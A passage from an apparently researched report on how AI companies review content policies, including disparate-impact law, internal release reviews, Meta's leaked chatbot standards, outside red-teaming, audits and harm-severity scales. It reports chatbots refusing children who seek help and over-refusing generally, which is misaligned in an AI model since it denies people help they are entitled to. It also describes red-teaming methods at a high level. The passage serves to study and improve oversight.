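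| Remaining objection | Trust and safety: recruiters can count the requirements each applicant meets and sort the list themselves. |
| Reply | The employer then chooses the criteria and can see how each applicant met them. |
| Decision-maker | Head of product, with name and date |
| When to reopen | A new model closes the gap, or complaints show that recruiters are getting round the rule. |

A company is more likely to leave out the remaining objection than any other entry. But if recruiters do start sorting the list, the next reviewer of the rule will need to know that somebody predicted it and why the executive went ahead.

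### What the lawyer's advice rests on

The law that the lawyer in this example applies has changed a good deal since 2025. The executive order against disparate-impact enforcement dates from April 2025, and that December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue without an agency's help. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley pursue an age-discrimination claim against Workday on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday sells software that screens job applications and was not the employer, so other developers have reason to follow the case.

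Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act would have required developers and deployers (the companies that use a system on customers or applicants) to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that companies use to make "consequential decisions" about people. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the legislature removed the duty of care and the requirement that deployers set up risk management programmes, among other provisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law also drops the annual impact assessments but retains duties to inform people and keep records.

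Colorado has therefore dropped the duty to look for discrimination but kept liability for it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that developers and deployers can be liable under existing discrimination law according to their relative fault, and that the new law voids certain indemnity clauses, in which one company agrees to cover another's losses. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) likewise notes that developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. If a court found a developer 30% at fault for a $1 million loss, the developer could not pass its $300,000 share by contract to the employer using its system. Goodwin's lawyers expect companies to keep using governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care.

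Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fault first. Enforcement may start late because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued the state. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in mid-2026 that a stay on enforcement covered both the new law and the old one. The stay was to last until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI would file that request only after the state had finished writing its detailed rules. It was also unclear whether federal policy would override the state law.

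The EU AI Act classes systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Older EU directives already prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

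It would be a mistake for the company to stop testing for differences between groups if it sells the product in Colorado and Ireland, though a lawyer who looked only at the policy of US agencies might advise it. Stopping would also be risky elsewhere in the United States, because an applicant can sue over an unequal result whether or not the company measured it, and without measuring it the company can't fix the problem before an applicant finds it.

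### Review before release at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each described in general terms how they review products before release. They explain what reviewers examine more clearly than who can block a release.

At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the usage policy, helps shape training, tests models and enforces the rules after release. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the team's fields as policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The list doesn't include ethics or law, though some ethicists and lawyers may work in policy. When team members write policy, they consider five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to people's autonomy. They use these as questions rather than a grading system, and also consider how likely misuse is and how far it could spread.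 Outside specialists help them test the policies.

Before a model comes out, the Safeguards team checks whether it follows the usage policy, how much it could help with dangerous work such as weapons or hacking, and whether its answers change with a person's race, gender or religion. In one review, staff found that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help people produce and spread spam, so before the launch they built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

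Anthropic's account does not specify who can block a release. A separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Under its October 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Anthropic has since revised the policy, which was never meant to settle disputes about stereotypes or medical advice.

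Google is the most explicit of the three about launch decisions. According to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" study the test results, the remaining risks and the measures against them, and then decide whether to launch. Google does not name these reviewers or say whether they are also responsible for a product's commercial success, a responsibility that would affect how freely they could reject it.

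Google's reviewers use a risk taxonomy to identify which risks matter for a given launch. It covers safety, privacy, security and problems such as unclear provenance. A product that generates sound or video must mark its output as AI-made, for example with Google's SynthID watermark. A product open to minors may need parental supervision and content suited to their age.

Microsoft has described the most detailed procedure. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned product, and a system sends them the requirements that apply. In its filing under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme for voluntary disclosure, the company distinguishes restricted uses, which have specific limits, from sensitive uses, which teams must report to its Office of Responsible AI. Teams also complete an impact assessment, in which they consider foreseeable uses that the system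 was not built or tested for.

A use counts as sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The job-ranking assistant would meet the first test. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. In the same year, almost 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a broader review.

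Three cases in the report show what these reviews can change:

- Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went to sensitive-use review because it can act for the user. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, a restriction close to the compromise on ranking applicants.
- Copilot Health combines users' questions with their medical records. The reviewers and the product team worried that it might answer without knowing enough, for instance if a user with calf pain didn't mention a recent long flight. The team designed it to ask follow-up questions and first released it to selected American adults.
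- MAI-Image-1, an image generator, sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, as in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block more harmless pictures.

In its account of these reviews, Microsoft does not say who can stop a release. The Office of Responsible AI gives "guidance", and assessment teams check the results at each release checkpoint. Above them is a Responsible AI Council of senior managers, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it declined to build and deploy certain applications, so someone has evidently used a power to refuse.

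### Meta's chatbot standards

A description of a review process can't show whether the reviewers would catch a bad rule. An internal Meta document that became public contained several bad rules.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of Meta's rules for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The full story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, describes what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

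The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example marked acceptable, a chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit language that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, and gave as an acceptable example a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write a false story about a living British royal's sexual health if it added that the story was untrue.

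In each case, someone who read only the category headings would have seen nothing wrong. The standards had a rule against hate speech and a limit on sexual language about children, but the harm was in the exceptions and examples. Annotators copy the exceptions and examples when they label data, so these matter more in practice than the headings.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from a platform producing it. Douek considered the legal question unsettled but the moral difference clear. The distinction might help explain the race exception. Social media moderators are used to deciding which users' opinions to leave up, and a rule that tolerates bigoted posts from users makes much less sense when the company's own product writes them.

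Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised. It had no comment on the race example and would not release the updated document.

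Senators responded within days. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and demanded every draft and version of the standards by 19 September. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) said that investigators intended to learn who had approved the standards and how long they had applied. Markey, a Democrat, urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots entirely and called the inclusion of the passage "inexplicable", whether or not it was an error. The Decoder reported that Meta then changed its chatbots so that they would not discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities, until it had built a new version.

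That month a court filing by New Mexico's attorney general revealed some of the company's internal arguments. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes messages from early 2024. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product offering adults romantic chatbots that portray minors was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a February message, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wanted to block such chatbots, so the safety staff seem to have won that argument.

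Employees wrote in March that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn off the chatbots, but that managers of the AI team had refused and said it was Zuckerberg's decision. According to notes from a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. Stone said that the state had picked documents to give a false picture, and that even these showed Zuckerberg opposing sexually explicit chatbots for younger users. The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, so the evidence for his views is second-hand.

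New Mexico had sued in December 2023, before Meta released the companions, and its case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million (Fortune, 2026). On 6 August, after a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a five-year fund. The order includes safeguards for AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. The judge refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. PBS News reported that the measures would protect only children in New Mexico, that Meta had no deadline for introducing them and that the company planned to appeal.

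On 26 August, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement of up to about $17 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) also reports a separate Texas settlement of more than $1 billion. The terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include daily time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states, but they do not mention AI chatbots. The deal needed a court's approval, and Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger protection for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

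These cases mostly concerned the design of social media, so the sums do not show what the chatbot rules cost Meta. The public documents also do not show how the passages about children got through review. The reviewers may have missed them among 200 pages, read them and agreed, or objected and been overruled. Meta's explanation that the passages contradicted its own policies best fits the first possibility, in which four sets of reviewers approved the document without noticing the contradiction.

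### How much power the reviewers have

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, suggests that Meta's safety staff were not unusual in having to argue from a weak position. The technology workers interviewed were responsible for bringing ethics into product development, but they struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships through which ethics staff learned about products and persuaded engineers. People who raised concerns often did so at personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

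Such interviews are good evidence of how the work feels and which obstacles recur, but they can't show how often reviewers fail. People who have lost arguments may be more willing to talk, and the study predates the large review programmes that Microsoft now describes. Still, the study suggests two signs that a review is only a formality. One is that reviewers first see a product after managers have announced its launch date, when they can usually suggest a warning label but not a different design. The other is that an executive can overrule reviewers without giving written reasons, so nobody can later check whether the objection was a good one.

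The number of reviews is weak evidence that reviewers influence products. Microsoft's count of 450 sensitive-use cases reflects its staff's workload, but its breakdown of them covers technologies and industries, not how many products the reviewers delayed, changed or turned down. Even a count of refusals could mislead, because teams that get advice early may drop their worst ideas before anybody refuses them. A better measure would be the share of products that changed after review, with examples as specific as Anthropic's spam controls or Microsoft's trampoline pictures.

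A company can also test its reviewers by inserting a few flaws into a draft policy, such as an exception that cancels the main rule, and seeing who reports them. Airport security managers run a similar test when they send fake weapons through the scanners. A review team that approves the planted flaws probably needs more time or shorter documents, and the company would learn this before the policy reached a product.

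## How outside experts and auditors review it

Reviewers inside a company may miss the same problems as the people who drafted its rules, and they can be overruled by their managers. Companies therefore also ask outsiders to check their rules and models, and some outsiders check them without being asked.

### Four kinds of outside review

Outside review can range from an hour's conversation with a psychologist to an audit that takes months. The table separates four kinds by timing, access and independence.

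| Kind of review | When it happens | What the reviewer can see | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a draft | Before the company settles its rules | Whatever drafts the company shares | Low: the company picks the adviser and can ignore the advice |
| Testing under contract | Usually before release | An unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards | Low to moderate: the company picks the testers and often controls what they publish |
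| Audit against a standard | At a release or at regular intervals | Internal records, test results and staff | Moderate, if somebody other than the company writes the standard |
| Testing without the company's consent | After release | Only what any customer can see | High: the company has no say in the questions or the report |

The office assistant from the previous section may list the requirements each job applicant meets but must not rank anyone. An adviser might warn that a requirement for ten unbroken years of work counts against mothers. A contracted tester could try to make the unreleased assistant rank people anyway. An auditor could check whether staff repeat the test on 200 CVs for every new model. A researcher without permission could buy a subscription and submit pairs of CVs, much as AI Forensics tested Apple's summaries from outside.

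### Anthropic's Policy Vulnerability Testing

Anthropic consults outside specialists in a process it calls Policy Vulnerability Testing. The specialists identify concerns in their own fields, and testers then give Claude difficult prompts on those subjects and compare its answers with the policy. Anthropic says its partners' fields include terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, and that the findings shape its policies, training and detection systems.

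Comparing Claude's answers with the policy can expose two kinds of fault. If Claude breaks a sound rule, engineers need to fix the training or a filter. If Claude follows the rule and the specialist still considers the answer dangerous, the rule needs changing, a fault that a test would miss if it only counted violations.

During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it can confidently state a registration deadline that has since changed. Anthropic then added a banner to Claude.ai that sent people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote, a voter information service.

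Drafters can easily overlook this hazard because nobody intends it. A category about users who spread election lies would not cover a voter who asks an honest question and gets an outdated answer. The banner was a quick fix that didn't require changing the model, but it presumably didn't reach people who used Claude through another company's app.

Specialists have also influenced how Claude is meant to answer. ThroughLine, an organisation that provides online crisis support, advised Anthropic on conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's training team used the advice to make Claude's answers more careful, so that it would not refuse to talk or misread what the user wanted. Anthropic's examples show that advice can change a product, but not how often, because Anthropic does not say how many concerns its partners have raised or how many it has turned down.

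### How OpenAI turns red teamers' findings into tests

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), staff first decide which subjects to test, based on early results, past policy problems and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, they give each subject a guiding question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

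OpenAI recruits outside testers based on the subjects it wants tested. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. The company also considers testers' profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. Some testers are individual experts, while others belong to academic groups or specialist firms.

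OpenAI then has to choose which version of the model outside reviewers will see. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but engineers may change it so much before release that the findings no longer apply. With the finished product, reviewers can see what users will face, including the company's enforcement, but by then people are already using it.

Testers usually record each finding in a fixed format, which makes it easier to reuse. Suppose a nurse finds that a model tells a patient to take methotrexate daily. Her report would contain the prompt, the answer, the category and a risk level such as "high", with the reason that daily use can be fatal. Staff can turn the report into a repeatable test by writing down what a correct answer must include and adding prompts about other weekly medicines. OpenAI has combined human-written prompts with program-generated ones, so one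 expert's finding can grow into a large test set. If staff run the set on every new model, they will notice when an update brings the fault back.

Red teamers can also find hazards that no list contains. While testing GPT-4o's speech, they found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Drafters of taxonomies for text-only models had little reason to list that hazard. In tests of DALL-E, red teamers found a gap in the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened them before release.

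Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's own teams generally set the initial priorities because they know the model best. Outsiders can add subjects, but they start from the company's idea of what might go wrong. The programme's sample questions also cover bias against groups in hiring, education and credit, but a report on a single answer would rarely reveal such bias.

### What child safety experts notice

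Child safety experts often judge a chatbot's answer by what it will do to the child, which a list of prohibited content does not capture. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft, interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. Many were licensed social workers, therapists, counsellors or psychologists. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted just under an hour.

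Starting from documented cases of abuse, neglect and online harm, the researchers used a language model to generate 100 scenarios and chose 12, including ones about bullying, eating disorders and abuse. They then sent a young person's message for each scenario to LMArena, a site that returns answers from two chatbots at a time. For each message they kept two answers that differed, for instance in length or in whether the chatbot refused. Each practitioner saw two or three scenarios, explained how they would respond to the child, and judged whether the chatbots' answers left the child better or worse off.

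| Young person's situation | Chatbot's answer | A practitioner's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-year-old wants gift ideas for a partner aged 33 | Suggests gifts | It ignores the age gap and misses a chance to help |
| A child does not have enough food at home | Advises talking to a parent | The parent may have an addiction that explains the lack of food |
| A child wants to run away | Recommends a place with safe housing, food and support | Many children are too young to find or judge such a place |

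A filter that looks for sexual, violent or illegal content would probably pass all three answers. Cha and colleagues call this kind of safety surface-level. They contrast it with practical safety, which depends on whether an answer is likely to improve the young person's situation. Even accurate information can fail the practical test. One practitioner said that telling children that school staff must report abuse might frighten them out of asking for help. Another said that children who play down what is happening to them may leave the conversation as soon as a chatbot calls it "abuse".

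Practitioners also objected to refusals, which many safety tests count as successes. One explained that when a child who has always been told that nobody will help finally asks, a refusal may teach the child never to ask again. A developer that rewards refusals to such messages trains the model to give the response these practitioners objected to. They preferred answers that acknowledged the child's feelings, asked about the situation before giving advice and directed the child to a person who could help. Egal and Taskin's later test of six chatbots suggests that chatbots are still weak at asking about the situation.

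The 19 experts sometimes disagreed. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought the advice could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. Some wanted chatbots to recommend nearby clinics, while others worried about asking children where they live. A vote would not settle such cases, because the right answer depends on facts about the child that the chatbot lacks. The chatbot can ask for some of these facts and give answers that don't depend on others. For example, one practitioner suggested listing the help available at each age, so the child doesn't have to give their age.

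Because the researchers chose answers that differed, the study cannot show how often chatbots answer badly. Each conversation had only one message and one answer, all the practitioners worked in the United States, and developers have since replaced many of the 2025 models. These limits matter less for finding gaps in a taxonomy, since one realistic example can be enough to show that a category is missing.

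### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for risks ranging from biological weapons to harm to society, and to prioritize research on societal risks, including "harmful bias and discrimination". Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had signed the commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors separately scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

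Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red teaming that covered every risk named in the commitment. Apple's 2024 technical report describes red teaming by taxonomy category, but outsiders can't tell which of the named risks those categories include. Apple was the only company that had not published the uses it considers inappropriate. Its 2025 developer agreement cites Acceptable Use Requirements, but these came too late to count.

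These scores measure what companies disclosed, so Apple may have tested more than it revealed. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the others had at least 15. But a promise that nobody can check gives the public little protection. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company has kept them.

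Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, showed that they "empower" their trust and safety teams, so even the top scorer had not documented that these staff had enough resources or authority. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults, and eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues link this to earlier research that found company policies discourage outside testing because researchers fear legal action. A researcher who tests a chatbot without permission may also lose their account for breaking the usage policy.

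### Auditors by 31 December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Each company promised to put in place internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work.

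The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has agreed to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement. The phrase "morally binding" comes from President Trump.

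The companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. Because the standards are internal, a company might choose both its auditor and the standards it is audited against, which would make the audit less independent.

The audits will probably not cover harm to groups unless a company chooses to include it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for companies to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not break into computer systems. Neither this account nor the list of deadlines mentions bias, stereotypes or worse service for some groups, although the 2023 commitments did name bias and discrimination. The auditor's task is to assess whether the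 company's controls work, so if a company has no control for biased hiring advice, the auditor may have nothing to assess.

An employer who sees that an assistant comes from an "independently audited" developer could assume that somebody has checked how it treats women. A requirement to audit for bias would help only if it covered the right systems. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* reports that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The same article warns that badly designed schemes could neglect the harms that affect people most.

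### Objections to reviewers the company chooses

Many outside reviewers depend on the company they review for money, and nearly all who see unreleased models depend on it for access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only a few of them and then write a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

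Companies can reply that an outsider who refuses their terms sees too little. Egal and Taskin could show that chatbots answered badly, but they could not look inside the companies to find out why. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gets access like an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

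Independence is harder to judge in Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

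A review can be useful even if the company under review pays for it. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow standards that the client did not write and can lose their licence for breaking them. Until AI auditors work under similar rules, readers can learn more about a review from who decided what it would examine and whether the reviewer could publish an unwelcome finding without the company's permission than from who paid for it.

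Anthropic says it keeps some details of its safety work secret because they could help malicious people or reveal commercial information. It therefore shows evaluators the details and has them publish their reasoning and conclusions. The argument for secrecy is strong for tests on biological weapons but much weaker for most harm to groups, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that an assistant shortlists fewer women. A company may still want to hide such results for fear of lawsuits, but doing so protects the company and harms the applicants.

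Another advantage of reviewers under contract is that they can start before release, while uninvited testers have to wait until the public is already exposed. But companies often lose some of this advantage by asking for advice after annotators have finished labelling data, when new categories would mean relabelling it. Sometimes they ask even later. OpenAI, for example, worked with clinicians on its models' answers to people in distress after reports that users had come to harm. Specialists who see the draft definitions before annotators begin can change them with little relabelling.

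Even well-timed advice may come from people who will never suffer the harm. Cha and colleagues give good reasons for interviewing practitioners instead of children. Research with children often needs a parent's consent, which tends to leave out those at highest risk, and children may hold back if researchers can't promise them confidentiality. Parents are a poor substitute because they may want different things from a chatbot than their children do, and may be the source of the danger.

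Practitioners also have limits, since they mainly know the children who reach a social worker or a clinic. Few of the reasons for consulting practitioners in place of the people affected apply to adults, so a developer could pay rejected job applicants to review its rules on hiring, or Muslims in India to judge answers in Hindi. It could also ask adults who were abused as children what they would have typed to a chatbot at age ten, and which answers would have made them stop typing.

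## Rating how severe a harm is

Reviewers can agree that a category belongs in a taxonomy and still disagree about how severe the harm is. The severity rating affects which faults engineers fix first and how many harmless requests a company is willing to block to prevent the harm. Raters usually consider some of these five criteria: how grave the harm is for each person, how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can undo it.

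### Scale, scope and irremediable character

The best-known test of severity comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles tell companies to judge severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as before. The UN's guide to the principles explains that a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

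The table applies the test to harms from earlier sections. The numbers for the two dosage errors are the made-up ones used before, and the number of job applicants is also invented.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells patients to take methotrexate daily | Bone-marrow failure or death | 20 people a year | Not a death |
| A chatbot gives the wrong dose of vitamin C | Upset stomach | 200 people a year | Patients recover within days |
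| An assistant ranks women's job applications lower | A lost chance of an interview | 20,000 people a year | Only while the job is still open |

The methotrexate error is clearly worse than the vitamin error, though it harms a tenth as many people. It is harder to compare with the hiring error, which is less grave but far more widespread. The test provides no way to weigh gravity against the number of people harmed, but it does include a rule that companies unable to deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The company should therefore correct the methotrexate answer today and look at the ranking before employers fill the jobs.

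Duration and vulnerability mostly affect severity through these three criteria. Methotrexate leaves the body through the kidneys, so a daily dose is even more dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A rater can record the added danger as greater gravity or greater vulnerability, but recording it as both would count it twice.

### Anthropic's five kinds of impact and seven factors

Anthropic's framework is broader, covering the five kinds of harm listed earlier, including physical harm and harm to people's autonomy. According to *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025), staff look at seven factors for each kind: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution and mitigation feasibility.

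Of these seven factors, only scale, affected populations and duration describe how severe a harm is. Likelihood is a separate matter. Anthropic doesn't define the other three, but causality and technology contribution presumably concern how far the AI system is responsible, and mitigation feasibility concerns whether the company can do anything about the harm. All seven are relevant to deciding what to do, but combining them into one severity score would be a mistake, because a death is no less severe when it is hard to prevent or when the victim could have found the same bad advice elsewhere. The list also omits reversibility, unless Anthropic counts it under duration.

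Anthropic acknowledges that the framework is not a formal grading system and has published no levels or weights for it, so outsiders can't check whether two teams would rank the same harms the same way. Anthropic does give two examples of how staff used it. For the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, they considered risks beyond spam, such as fraud through banking software and phishing through messaging tools, and set stricter thresholds for enforcement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they weighed the harm of answering against the drawbacks of refusing, and the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals. That reduction is evidence that staff took the drawbacks of refusing seriously, but it doesn't show that they ranked the harms correctly.

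### Scales in use

Developers can choose from several formal scales for grading severity. One early method was to give the worst part of a category its own label. In 2022 Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described a moderation system whose public version had labels for "hate" and "hate/threatening", and for "violence" and "violence/graphic". The violence labels are still in use. According to the definitions in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), both cover depictions of death, violence or physical injury, and the second requires graphic detail. The difference between the two violence labels is therefore how vivid a text is, which is not a reliable measure of harm, since a pathologist's report can be graphic without harming anyone.

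*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for Singapore's government that builds two ordered severity levels into the classifier. For example, discriminatory statements are level 1 and hate speech is level 2. Any text that reaches level 2 also reaches level 1, so the classifier never gives level 2 a higher probability than level 1. Scores of 0.9 for level 1 and 0.3 for level 2 would mean that a text is very probably discriminatory but probably not hate speech. Two separate classifiers could return 0.3 and 0.9, which makes no sense on an ordered scale.

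Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial filter, has a longer scale. *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* explains that the text model scores each category from 0 to 7. Customers can merge neighbouring scores into 0, 2, 4 and 6, which are the only scores available for images. Microsoft's newer documentation calls these four levels safe, low, medium and high. The score is meant to reflect the consequences of showing the content, but the definitions in the *Transparency Note* mainly describe the content itself. Level 4 includes demeaning language about identity groups and the promotion of harm "at medium intensity". Level 6 includes explicit instructions for severe harm, and extreme or illegal forms of harm.

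MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates events instead of texts. A language model reads reports in the public AI Incident Database and rates each incident for 13 types of harm on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten types come from a taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. One incident can score on several types. For example, a chatbot that talks someone into a bad investment might cause both financial and psychological harm.

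On CSET's older scale, two people independently gave each incident one overall rating. The definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* count near misses as well as actual harm. "Moderate", for instance, covers incidents in which people were injured or nearly injured, but not killed. The raters judged 46 incidents negligible and six severe.

| Scale | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
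| OpenAI's violence labels | No label | Violence: depicts death, violence or injury | Violence/graphic: the same in graphic detail |
| LionGuard 2, for hate | No breach | Level 1: discriminatory statements | Level 2: hate speech |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0, safe | 2, low; 4, medium: demeaning or intimidating language, promotion of harm | 6, high: explicit and severe instructions, damage or abuse |
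| CSET's older scale | Negligible: small inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | Minor: limited damage to property or civil liberties; moderate: injury or a near miss | Severe and above |
| MIT tracker | Negligible, including no reported harm of that type | Three levels | Catastrophic |

How severe the methotrexate answer is rated depends on what the scale measures. The content filter Microsoft offers with its models has four harm categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. "Take it daily" fits none of them, so the filter would probably grade a fatal answer "safe". The MIT tracker covers physical harm, but only after someone has been hurt and somebody else has reported it. A developer who wants to rate the answer before release needs a scale based on foreseeable consequences.

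### Combining severity with likelihood

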